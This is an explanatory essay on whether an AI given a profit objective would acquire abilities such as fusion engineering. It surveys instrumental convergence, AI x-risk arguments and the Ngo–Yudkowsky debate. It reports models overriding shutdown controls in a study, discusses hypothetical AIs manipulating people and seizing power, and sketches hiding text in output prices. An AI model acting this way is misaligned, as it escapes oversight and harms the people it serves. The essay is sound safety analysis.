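# Would a narrow AI with a business goal learn to engineer fusion power?

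## The question and three systems it could be about

An AI system's objective is the quantity its makers train or instruct it to increase, and its capabilities are what it can do. People who study AI risk disagree about how far objectives determine capabilities. Some think a system learns little beyond what its training rewards and provides information about. Others think a general enough system with a demanding goal would acquire whatever abilities the goal requires, including some its makers never considered.

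A business example makes the disagreement concrete. A company hands its operations to an AI system and sets it one objective, to maximise profit. Energy is a large cost, and cheap fusion power would cut it. Would the system therefore learn to engineer fusion power? (The pairing of a profit goal with fusion is only an illustration, and nobody's official thought experiment.)

Fusion power is electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones, as they do in the Sun. To produce it, engineers have to heat a gas until it becomes a plasma, in which electrons have come loose from the nuclei, and hold the plasma together long enough to get out more energy than the plant uses. Fusion appeals to companies because it promises energy that Becker (2025), writing in *Fortune*, describes as clean, cheap and abundant. More than 30 companies now pursue it, according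 to Google DeepMind (2026), but much of the physics of plasmas remains poorly understood. Few people have the ability to engineer fusion power, and that ability is far removed from anything in a company's sales records.

### Useful, able, inclined

The fusion question combines three separate questions: whether fusion would serve the system's objective, whether the system could engineer it, and whether the system would try. A quick yes or no answer usually mixes them up.

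Usefulness is a fact about the company's accounts. Say it takes in $1,000 million a year and spends $900 million, of which $300 million goes on energy. Its profit is $100 million. Halve the energy bill and the profit is $250 million. That is true whatever is running the company, including a spreadsheet. (Whether the saving would ever repay the cost of developing a reactor is a further calculation.)

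Having a goal is not evidence that a system can achieve it. Becker reports that in 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also chairman of the fusion company Helion and one of its main investors. He had good reason to want fusion to work, but that didn't mean he could design a fusion reactor himself.

Another question is what the system would actually do. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) separate capability, what models can do, from propensity, what they tend to choose. They gave ten models workplace-style computer tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut, such as overriding a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The tasks don't resemble reactor design, so the rate can't be applied to fusion, but it illustrates that a model can have a useful option and usually not take it.

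An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. This idea tempts people to assume that if fusion would be useful to a system, the rest follows. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them, and that even harmless-looking goals could lead to harmful behaviour. The standard illustration is a chess robot, which needs computing power to run and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that the robot will develop subgoals to get both, and that these will motivate it to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals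 would tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Fusion fits easily on the usual lists of these goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for example, includes better engineering and acquiring basic resources such as matter and free energy.

The chess example gives the robot only a reason to rob a bank. An ordinary chess program has the same reason, if it has reasons at all, but it can only output chess moves.

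In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates Bostrom's thesis into a claim and an inference. The claim, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The inference is from there to Goal Pursuit (a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things). This inference is shaky because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

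Thorstad disputes the inference that a system will pursue something because it is useful. The fusion argument also needs the system to achieve what it pursues, and a strong reason to pursue something doesn't make a system able to achieve it. People with incurable illnesses have a very strong reason to find a cure, but nearly all of those who try fail. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) correctly treats convergence as a conditional thesis: given capability and goal-directedness, behaviours such as acquiring resources may become useful. (RLVR is training by trial and reward on tasks whose answers a program can check.) Because the thesis assumes capability, it can't be used to show that a system would become capable.

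Pursuing a goal can lead a system to develop the ability to achieve it if the system has a way to turn effort into learning, such as studying, running experiments, or paying for help. Whether it has one depends on the kind of system, and "an AI with a business goal" could describe several very different kinds.

### Where a system's abilities come from

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets these numbers by running the network on an example, scoring the output, and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting behaviour depends on the objective, which is what the training scores, and on the training domain, which is the range of data, situations and actions that the training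 covers. The objective can be much wider than the domain, as when a network is trained to increase profit, which nearly anything in the world can affect, using only a table of past sales.

Language models begin with pretraining. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training pushes down a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the network was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The text is a vast and mixed body of writing, with plasma physics in it as well as earnings reports. A network that has picked up nothing about plasmas will predict plasma physics papers badly, and its loss on them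 will be higher. So pretraining puts some pressure on the network to learn physics, even though nobody involved has set physics as a goal. (How much physics, and whether it is the kind an engineer needs, is another matter.)

Developers then apply post-training, which shapes the pretrained model for particular tasks or behaviour, such as answering questions or following instructions. Some post-training teaches the model to imitate good examples. Some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If none of the attempts contains a useful step towards a reactor, no reward can make such steps more common.

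Post-training can also make a model seem to have gained an ability when it has only begun to use one it already had. This is called elicitation, and it is easy to confuse with transfer, which is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. Transfer can help, as it usually does when an Italian speaker learns Spanish, but it can also hurt performance or have no effect.

With these terms the fusion question splits into three, one for each kind of system.

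System A is a narrow optimiser. The company trains it from scratch on business data only: sales, prices, stock levels, supplier contracts and power bills. It can only change prices, place orders and move shifts. Energy appears in its data as a cost per kilowatt-hour, which doesn't show whether the electricity came from coal or fusion. System A might well learn that power is cheaper at night and move work to those hours, but any skill at fusion would have to transfer from pricing and purchasing. It is the only one of the three systems for which the question makes sense exactly as people tend to ask it, with the system learning fusion engineering through training on a business goal.

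System B is a pretrained general model that the company instructs or post-trains to run the business. The obvious starting point is a commercial language model, such as one from OpenAI's GPT series. "Maximise profit" may be only a line in its instructions. System B may know a good deal of plasma physics, but it learned that in pretraining, before it was given the business goal, and would know it just as well if the company had set it to answering customer complaints. So if System B could engineer fusion, that would be no evidence that the business goal had taught it to. People may call it a narrow AI because its job is narrow, but its training covered a broad range of subjects.

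System C is a general agent (a system that takes many actions in sequence towards a goal). After deployment, it can keep learning and acquiring resources such as money, computing power, simulators, laboratory time or staff. Its abilities on the first day therefore matter less than what it could learn or buy over the following years. Its goal can affect its abilities by influencing what it studies, but only if it already has a general ability to learn difficult subjects. The profit goal does not provide that ability either.

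The border between Systems B and C is blurry. System B would more or less become System C if it had a lasting memory, a budget and permission to train other models. "Engineer" is also harder to define for System C, because if it pays a fusion company for a reactor, it gets fusion power the way an investor does. The border between Systems A and B is much sharper, because physics was part of System B's training but not System A's.

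### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

The case for worrying about AI catastrophe depends on systems having both bad objectives and great ability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) starts with agents much more intelligent than people and argues that if their objectives were problematic, they would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans.

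In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, outlines the basic case for existential risk from AI in order to look for holes in it. She imagines an advanced AI whose sole objective is to "maximize company revenue". It might profit the company for a time, but after gathering "the influence and wherewithal", it would pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Grace uses the example to support the premise that it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later.

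The revenue example does not explain where the system's ability comes from, and does not need to, because the outline starts from the assumption that people build *superhuman* AI systems. It later describes these systems winning control through extraordinary skill at technology design and strategy, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement, or by slowly accumulating power and resources. That describes System C, so the example is not evidence that a revenue goal makes a system superhuman.

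The mistake would have practical consequences. If a profit goal were enough to produce every ability useful for profit, any pricing program could become a reactor designer, and a company could not make one safer by restricting its data and actions. If abilities come from broad training and later learning, the worry applies mainly to Systems B and C, and restricting the training domain is a real safety measure for System A. That measure has a limit, because influencing people is much closer to business than plasma physics is. A system that learned to negotiate, advertise and lobby could get partway through the revenue example without being any good at fusion engineering.

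Grace's own objections are mostly about whether a system would try. She describes a world in which some AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible in the way a person with that job would. They plan and forecast, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't give them that pattern of behaviour. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, so the market may not reward relentless maximisers. The goal's time horizon also matters. Grace points out that a player whose main aim is to win the current game, with the clock running, would be foolish to use those minutes collecting resources that might improve their chess later. This is a decent answer to the chess robot example, and it also applies to an AI that a company judges on this quarter's profit.

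Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already deals with Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Both positions allow for a system that is able to do something drastic but never does it. For example, the story doesn't rule out that the Walmart systems are capable of nanotechnology.

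In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth instead supposes that a user asks GPT-N, some future language model, for a cheap and simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works. The user shares the plans online, where they can't be taken back, and cheap clean power spreads. But the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have told the user this if asked, but nobody thought to ask.

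Wentworth assumes from the first line that GPT-N can design a fusion generator, and asks whether the result would be safe when the humans involved don't know which questions to ask. His scenario includes no business goal or scheming machine. He says explicitly that his problem goes away if GPT-N can't design fusion generators. So the scenario isn't evidence that a language model would have this ability, though it does give a reason to care whether one does.

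One commenter on the post disputes the assumption, arguing that most text about fusion reports that no working reactor exists yet and the rest is by cranks or novelists, so a text predictor asked for a reactor design would probably write more of the same. This objection is serious for a model fresh from pretraining, but weaker for a System B whose post-training has rewarded it for solving problems, because it is largely about what the model would write, which can leave out much of what the model has learned. Another commenter complains that the scenario treats design as the only hurdle and ignores the need to obtain materials. This applies to all three systems, since someone would still have to build the reactor even if the design were correct.

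## The case that a business objective would not teach fusion

For System A, the narrow optimiser that a company trains from scratch on business data, there is a short argument that the answer is no. It has four premises:

1. Training keeps only those changes that improve a system's score on the training domain.
2. Business data carry almost no information about plasmas, magnets or neutron damage (the harm that fast neutrons from the reaction do to a reactor's walls).
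3. Partial knowledge of fusion earns no reward, so no gradual path leads to the full ability.
4. The system's outputs may be unable to express a reactor design at all.

Therefore System A would not acquire the ability to engineer fusion power.

The conclusion is right about System A. But the first premise is false as worded, and the other three depend on details of the company and its data, so fairly small changes to the example can make the argument fail.

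### What training keeps

An adjustment that improves the score can also change what the network does on inputs that were not in its training, and nothing undoes that change if it doesn't hurt the score. So a system can gain abilities that its training never scored.

K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that abilities outside a system's task require extra resources, such as a larger network and more time to train and run it, so training that takes those resources into account will exclude such abilities. Just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. This pressure is weaker if a company doesn't care how many resources the system uses.

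A weaker premise still holds, which is that training on prices doesn't push System A towards fusion and any skill at it would be a by-product. Researchers have measured by-products of this kind in language models, which start from far broader training. Practice at pricing could conceivably make a system better at forecasting in general, but it can't supply the many particular facts that fusion engineering also depends on, such as how quickly a given steel turns brittle under neutron bombardment.

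### What the data contain

Drexler says that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. He allows that inference can add to what a system was given, but only within limits. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article by knowing physics but no language.

Information theory makes this precise. Let F be the facts about fusion engineering, D the business data, and M the trained system. The mutual information I(F; D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about F. If the training program computes M from D, using nothing else that depends on F, then

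I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D).

This is called the data processing inequality, and no training method or bigger network gets around it. If D is a table of sales and power bills, the right-hand side is close to zero, because the bills would look the same whether a fusion reactor's walls lasted two years or twenty.

The inequality limits which facts a system can have, but not what it can work out from them. Yudkowsky (2017) recounts in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It could do this without records of human games because the rules of Go determine which moves are good, and finding those moves takes only computation. But the rules were an input, and a simulator could play the same part for fusion. The premise about data therefore has to cover everything the makers put into the system, including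 any rules and simulators, neither of which System A gets.

The premise is weaker for real companies, which keep more than sales tables. A supermarket's electricity contract might contain no physics, but an energy company could have a feasibility study for a fusion plant, and a company that makes superconducting magnets would have many relevant engineering documents. If System A trains on these, the inequality no longer rules out much.

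Even with the text in its data, a system learns from it only if doing so improves its score. Say the company trains System A to read contracts and predict next year's costs. The price clauses help with that, but an appendix on neutron shielding mostly doesn't, so training does little to make the system retain anything from it. If the company instead trains the system to predict every next word in its files, a word in the appendix counts as much as a word in a price clause. That is pretraining on a small body of text, and it moves the system toward becoming System B.

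As with System B, a narrow job doesn't imply narrow knowledge. Drexler's own example is machine translation. Developers train translation systems on open-ended text, and broad knowledge of the world can improve the translations.

### Rewards that never arrive

Suppose that making any profit from fusion takes 12 correct steps in a row, that a system choosing at random has a one in ten chance of getting each step right, and that the reward comes only after the twelfth. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then one in 10^12. At one attempt a day, the average wait is about 2.7 billion years. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, so the system's chance of success does not improve with practice.

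Now suppose that each correct step earns a reward, and that the system keeps that step and moves on to the next. It needs ten tries per step on average, or 120 tries in total. The odds of guessing every step at once are unchanged, but the system can now find the steps one at a time.

The 10^12 figure is less of an obstacle if attempts are quick and cheap. A computer that could make and check a million attempts a second would need about 12 days on average. A business can't do that with reactors, because each serious attempt takes years and a great deal of money.

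A system can still learn when its rewards are delayed, and the example doesn't show otherwise. AlphaGo Zero also got its reward only at the end of a game, after perhaps 200 moves. It could learn because it played against itself. One side wins every game however badly both play, so even random moves earn a reward about half the time. A company building reactors has no equivalent of this, since it doesn't get paid for a bad reactor just for outperforming a copy of itself.

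Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related point in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan. People have bred dogs for a long time, and in some abstract sense this selection rewards dogs for taking over the world. Nobody worries about it, because breeding doesn't actually push dogs in that direction. Ngo was talking about motives, but the point also applies to abilities. The highest profit a company could make might well involve fusion, but training a system to increase profit doesn't mean it will get anywhere near that maximum. System A will probably just learn to set sensible prices.

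This premise is much weaker if training rewards general problem-solving. If there are still 12 unrewarded steps but the chance of getting each one right rises from one in ten to one in two, an attempt succeeds once in 4,096 times. If the chance rises to four in five, it succeeds about once in 15. Carl Shulman makes the general point in a comment on a 2021 written debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, saying that reducing the error rate per step in long chains of reasoning could have "very superlinear effects" in fields such as programming and engineering.

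A business could reward such skills without anyone thinking of fusion. Ngo tells Filan that a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but one that faces long time horizons, many kinds of environment or very little data needs more than memory. Setting tomorrow's prices is a task of the first kind, while planning a supply chain over five years and negotiating with suppliers is much closer to the second. The company's profits would reward many of the intermediate skills that such planning requires.

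Partial knowledge of fusion would earn a supermarket nothing, but it would directly earn money for some other companies. A company that makes superconducting magnets, for example, profits from one part of the skill, because those magnets go into hospital scanners as well as many designs for fusion reactors.

But better reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts. A superb problem-solver that has seen only power bills still doesn't know how steel behaves in a reactor. So rewarding general skills matters for System A only if the company also broadens the data.

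### What the system can output

A pricing system for a shop with 500 products might output 500 prices every night, each between one cent and $100, which the shop puts on its shelves. Because the system can only output prices, it could not give anyone a reactor design, even if it had learned a great deal about plasma physics.

Nothing in the training would lead the system to encode text in its prices, although this is possible. Each price has 10,000 possible values, which is about 13.3 bits, so 500 prices can carry roughly 830 bytes a night, or one paragraph of text. Over enough years, the system could send a technical document to somebody who had the key, but the shop would notice that its prices had become nonsense.

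A better objection is that restricting a system's outputs limits what it can deliver but not what it has learned. Engineers can replace the last stage of a network, and if the network had somehow learned plasma physics, this might elicit that knowledge. So the premise about outputs shows only that the pricing system, as deployed, can't output a fusion design. To show that it never learned how to make one, the argument has to rely on the training data.

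The premise is also false for any system that writes free text. A business AI that emails suppliers can express a reactor design in the same sense that an engineer can.

### Chess, Go and AlphaZero

People who doubt that a narrow system would branch out usually point to game-playing programs. Chess programs have been far better than any human for decades, but they can only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's more general observation that many machines and nonhuman animals already outperform humans in narrow domains.

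AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, is a more interesting case because it was superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three, but it trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play Go, let alone set prices. So AlphaZero's method was fairly general and each system that the method produced was narrow. The fusion question is about a trained system, so the narrowness is the relevant fact. (Someone who asks what the same method could do with a different training domain is asking about something else.)

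In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo argues that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges" with much less generality than people expected. Chess once seemed the pinnacle of human reasoning, he writes, but the algorithm that solved it is "essentially useless for real-world tasks". Systems that beat humans at Go are "nowhere near generalising to anything else", and he says the same about systems that play the video games StarCraft and DOTA or predict how proteins fold. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI systems were superhuman at programming and many kinds of scientific research.

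This is good evidence that a system can be extremely good at a hard task without being good at anything else, so a superhuman record in business wouldn't show that a system could do physics. It isn't evidence that every narrow-looking task must produce only narrow ability. Ngo's prediction is even compatible with a system that engineers fusion well before anyone builds fully general AI, though presumably its makers would have trained it on something relevant.

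Games are also an extreme case, because everything that matters is on the board, whereas prices depend on wars, weather and fashion. Ngo himself thinks there is a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He thinks a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to represent them abstractly, and that if the patterns come from the real world, the system will gradually improve its model of the world. On that view, the chess analogy works well for a system that sees only a sales table, but much less well for one that reads all of a company's correspondence.

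### Hanson's many domains and Drexler's services

The economist Robin Hanson expects competence to come from a very large number of separately learned skills and pieces of knowledge, with no single trick that provides them all. That would make the fusion story unlikely even for a less restricted system. An AI Impacts summary of an interview with him emphasises the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments. If he's right, a system that has mastered retail still has to learn most of what fusion requires.

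Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, who thinks it could, took AlphaGo Zero's success with a simple design as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that programmers already have many simple, general tools that are superhuman at something, such as methods for sorting lists, but still solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool. Both readings are possible because the result came from a single small domain.

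Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compares the issue to the size of companies. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one dominant firm. Most scholars now disagree, because a firm does better to buy many of the things it needs than to make them. Hanson expects AI systems with a much larger scope will likewise need much more internal structure than the systems of 2019.

No theorem settles this. "No free lunch" theorems show that no computable intelligence can perform well in every possible environment, but as *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out, doing well in most of the environments that actually come up would be enough. The post also conjectures that generalists might be far worse than specialists, which would favour Hanson.

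Drexler's report describes an economy that fits Hanson's view. It consists of many AI services rather than one general agent, and each service does a bounded task, such as translation or developing new services. AI could well design a fusion plant in this economy, but somebody would develop a design service for the purpose, so the company's pricing service wouldn't do it. Drexler adds that under the right optimisation pressures, a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource won't develop the same ability internally. A business system that can call an engineering service is therefore even less likely to learn engineering itself.

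Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler at length, and in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he called them important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Hanson's essay quotes other objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to arrive first but thought a single unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. His reason was that in deep learning, training a whole system together has tended to work better than assembling it from parts. Another objection is that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient.

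Language models have since strengthened the critics' case considerably. Drexler reviewed his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and wrote that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas language models use one general technology for many tasks, such as translation, answering medical questions and writing code. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument that general systems would be more complex to build. He still thought his broad picture fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks. He also still thought that people can often infer the limits of a system's knowledge without understanding its internals.

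*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is blunter about the same gap. It reads the report as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. It says this neglects foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. That is the difference between System A and System B. Drexler's points about missing information still hold for a model trained from scratch, but a foundation model given a pricing job was not trained that way.

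Hanson has changed his view less. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he says that technologies which broadly improve abilities are rare. He also gives a probability of "much less than one percent" to a scenario in which a single project's AI suddenly and secretly grows very powerful and its goals change radically. That estimate combines several unlikely conditions, including secrecy and the owners failing to notice, so it can't be read as his probability that a general model could learn fusion. His claim that such technologies are "rare" also allows for exceptions, and language models look like one.

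### Which systems the argument covers

The argument applies to a system if its makers train it from scratch, if what they put into it contains little about fusion (or the fusion content never affects the score), and if it can't get more information later. Ordinary pricing models and programs that only schedule shifts both qualify. The size of the network and the profit at stake don't matter. The conclusion is safer if the system's outputs are restricted, but it doesn't depend on that.

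The argument does not settle what would happen if a company trained System A on a magnet manufacturer's files. Someone would have to check how much of the necessary engineering the files contain and whether understanding it better improves the system's score. Even then, a few relevant documents would teach far less than System A would need to design a whole reactor.

For System B, the argument applies only to the business post-training, which adds almost no facts about plasmas. It does not address how much fusion engineering System B learned in pretraining. The post-training might also improve System B's general problem-solving, which would help it better apply the physics it had already learned.

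Most of the argument does not apply to System C, because it can seek out missing information and its outputs are hardly restricted. The long wait for profit is still an obstacle, but a smaller one than in the 12-step example, because an agent that plans can check a step by calculation or experiment without waiting for that step to earn money.

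## The case that one goal can produce general ability

Running a company well means solving many different problems. A system might solve them with many separate tricks or with one general problem-solving ability. People who expect a business goal to lead to surprising abilities think that intense enough training will tend to produce the general ability first. Such an ability isn't limited to the problems that produced it, so a system could become able to do physics even though its training never rewarded physics.

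A System A with general ability would still need facts about fusion. It couldn't design a reactor from sales data, but it might learn to if somebody provided a library and a laboratory. The argument is about whether a business goal would produce such a system.

### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how abilities are connected on 5 and 8 September 2021, in chat channels run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. One question was whether people could build an AI that was superhuman at something useful, such as mathematics or designing molecular machines, but too limited to take over the world.

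Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any point he made to Ngo as his main argument. He said he chooses his points according to what the other person finds hard to accept, so someone else would have heard different ones. He and Shah discussed this again by email after Shah drafted a newsletter summary that used the phrase anyway. His points are therefore best read as answers to Ngo rather than as a complete theory.

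In one of these answers, Yudkowsky argued that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to driving blue cars well. The two tasks have so much in common that the patterns training finds for red cars will be very near the ones needed for blue cars. A developer could perhaps train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability.

He accepted that a network could in principle drive red cars but not blue ones. But he claimed that the first good red-car driver that training produces will probably be able to drive blue cars too. This seems right, since steering and braking don't depend on the car's colour. It isn't guaranteed, because a network that had learned to find the edge of its bonnet by looking for red would do badly in a blue car, though a little practice would probably fix that.

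Yudkowsky also pointed out that the human brain has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people design cars. He had used this example years earlier against Hanson, who expected competence to come from many separately learned skills. He now said that the language model GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even he had argued for. GPT-3 is good evidence that one learning method can cover many subjects, but weaker evidence about narrow training, because it learned from a huge and varied body of text.

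Ngo then suggested an AI trained only to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. He thought it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo underestimated how much the skills overlap because he didn't know what proving theorems requires. He said humans prove theorems by reusing their ways of reasoning about stone handaxes and other humans, and that someone who understood how they do this would find it more plausible that a theorem-prover could go on to chip handaxes and manipulate people.

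Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because if we don't know how different human abilities work, we will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never learned about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. I don't see how either man could win on this point, since not knowing how theorem proving works is little more than a reason to be unsure how far it generalises.

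Humans also progressed from handaxes to theorems, so their example doesn't show that an AI could go from theorems to handaxes. Almost every practical task involves some mathematics, but a proof in number theory requires no knowledge of flint. This objection is strong against the theorem-prover but weaker against a business AI, which would start with practical matters and people, as humans did.

### Deep but narrow

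Ngo imagined a mind that would understand mathematics more deeply than humans do, but perhaps nothing else, or only some other sciences. Yudkowsky had allowed for something different, a shallow system that memorises an enormous number of proof patterns through self-play and searches them very thoroughly. It might prove something slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

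The two agreed that a narrow system could be very good at a hard task, but disagreed about whether it could become that good through deep understanding and stay narrow. Yudkowsky later mentioned John von Neumann, who was an accomplished mathematician but also formed opinions about politics. This is weak evidence about AI, because von Neumann had a human brain, and human brains come with an interest in other people whether or not mathematics requires one.

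Yudkowsky had a more general reason to expect deep ability to be broad. Some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. An easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together, and many search methods will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

A rough calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose each separate trick takes up one unit of a network's capacity, and a general method takes up 200. For a pricing task with 50 subproblems, the tricks are cheaper. For a whole company with 5,000 subproblems, the general method is 25 times cheaper, if it really does solve them all. So the argument gets stronger as the task gets broader. (It also needs half of a general method to be worth something, since training improves a network by small steps.)

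Yudkowsky doubted that training like GPT-3's would produce these deep patterns, and described GPT-3 as a great many memorised shallow patterns interacting. In a later conversation with Ngo, he granted that what GPT-3 could do with shallow patterns was some evidence for a rival view. A system that relies on shallow patterns can be very useful to a business without having the general ability that engineering fusion power would require.

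Ngo thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than running a company is. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation, awareness of their own thinking and the ability to act coherently over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that mathematicians pursue goals too, such as proving small theorems on the way to larger ones. But he agreed that a theorem-prover would plausibly be slower to generalise to taking over the world, and he said that profitable tasks seemed "much more problematic". Neither was talking about fusion, but both thought running a company took more general ability than proving theorems.

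Ngo gave another example of an ability that might be missing. An AI trained to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days might become very good at them, but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because it had never needed to develop a long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that a language model had, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised that an ability could extend by a factor of ten. But handling longer text is a very mild kind of generalisation compared with going from groceries to plasma physics, and the model's designers had built it to handle long text.

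### Nobody bred humans for rocketry

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans didn't need many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering before they could land on the Moon.

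His explanation is that good capabilities form a kind of well that systems slide into, because many different training scenarios teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies whenever people pool their apples and divide them up. They don't determine the system's goal, so on this view a profit-seeker and a paperclip-maker would develop the same capabilities.

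Soares says he is summarising his view of this coming jump, not arguing for it. His view also relies on "many different training scenarios", and the developers in his story put their AI into lots of video games and simulated environments. A table of sales and power bills is only one scenario, so his claim applies much more naturally to Systems B and C than to System A.

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a case very close to the business example. Shah had asked for a concrete story of how a dangerous AI would come about, and Yudkowsky suggested that developers might scale up something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being given the rules. Shah asked how it would be trained, and whether it would, for example, control a robot and be rewarded for making a number in a bank account go up.

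Yudkowsky instead described a system that plays all the video games, predicts all the text and images, solves randomly generated puzzles and does physical tasks with robots. It starts trying to manipulate people while the researchers are still debating whether to let it trade stocks. In this story, the general ability comes from an extremely broad training domain and exists before anyone gives the system a financial goal. That doesn't show he thinks a bank balance would fail as a training goal, but he didn't choose one when he had to say where the ability would come from.

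Proponents cite human evolution as evidence that one goal can produce general ability. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through its relatives), and it produced a species that builds nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky described to Ngo one way this might have happened. Early gains in intelligence could have come from something like sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes. At some point, reproductive success came to depend heavily on outwitting other humans, which required modelling them. People could then model themselves too, which helped make their intelligence general. Throughout this process, humans lived on the same savannah and selection still favoured genetic fitness.

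Ngo suggested measuring the pressure towards generality by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs molecular machines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at its job. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities weren't all selected for directly either. Our ancestors gained no fitness from nuclear power plants, but the genes that helped them chip handaxes and scheme against each other also made power plants possible.

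Ngo answered that this happened only because each generation of humans has to learn afresh. A human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so parents can't pass on most of what they know through their genes. Each child has to work it out or learn it from others, so evolution favoured brains that are good at learning. Yudkowsky had already agreed that this genetic bottleneck is a reason humans generalise.

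A neural network has no such bottleneck. Once System A has learned that umbrellas sell well in the rain, it keeps that rule for as long as training goes on, and it can add another for ice cream. The closest equivalent of a new generation would be a business that changes so fast that old rules soon stop working. A system running such a business would gain more from learning quickly.

The bigger problem is that evolution selected much more strongly for a general understanding of the world than narrow training does. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, raise children and deal with rivals, and they had eyes and hands to do it with. Understanding almost anything around them better could help. A pricing system receives only columns of numbers, and learning about the rest of the world would hardly improve its prices. Genetic fitness is a single objective, as profit is, but its training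 domain was a large part of the physical and social world. Human evolution therefore shows that general ability can develop alongside a single objective if the training is very broad, but not what happens when the objective is broad and the training is narrow.

People have had much the same brains for about 100,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody could build a rocket. The engineers who eventually sent people to the Moon had schools, books, wind tunnels and many failed launches to learn from. Evolution gave people an ability to learn rocketry under the right conditions, which is a good reason to take System C seriously. Humans are a weak example of general intelligence delivering fusion, though, because they have yet to build a fusion plant that sells electricity.

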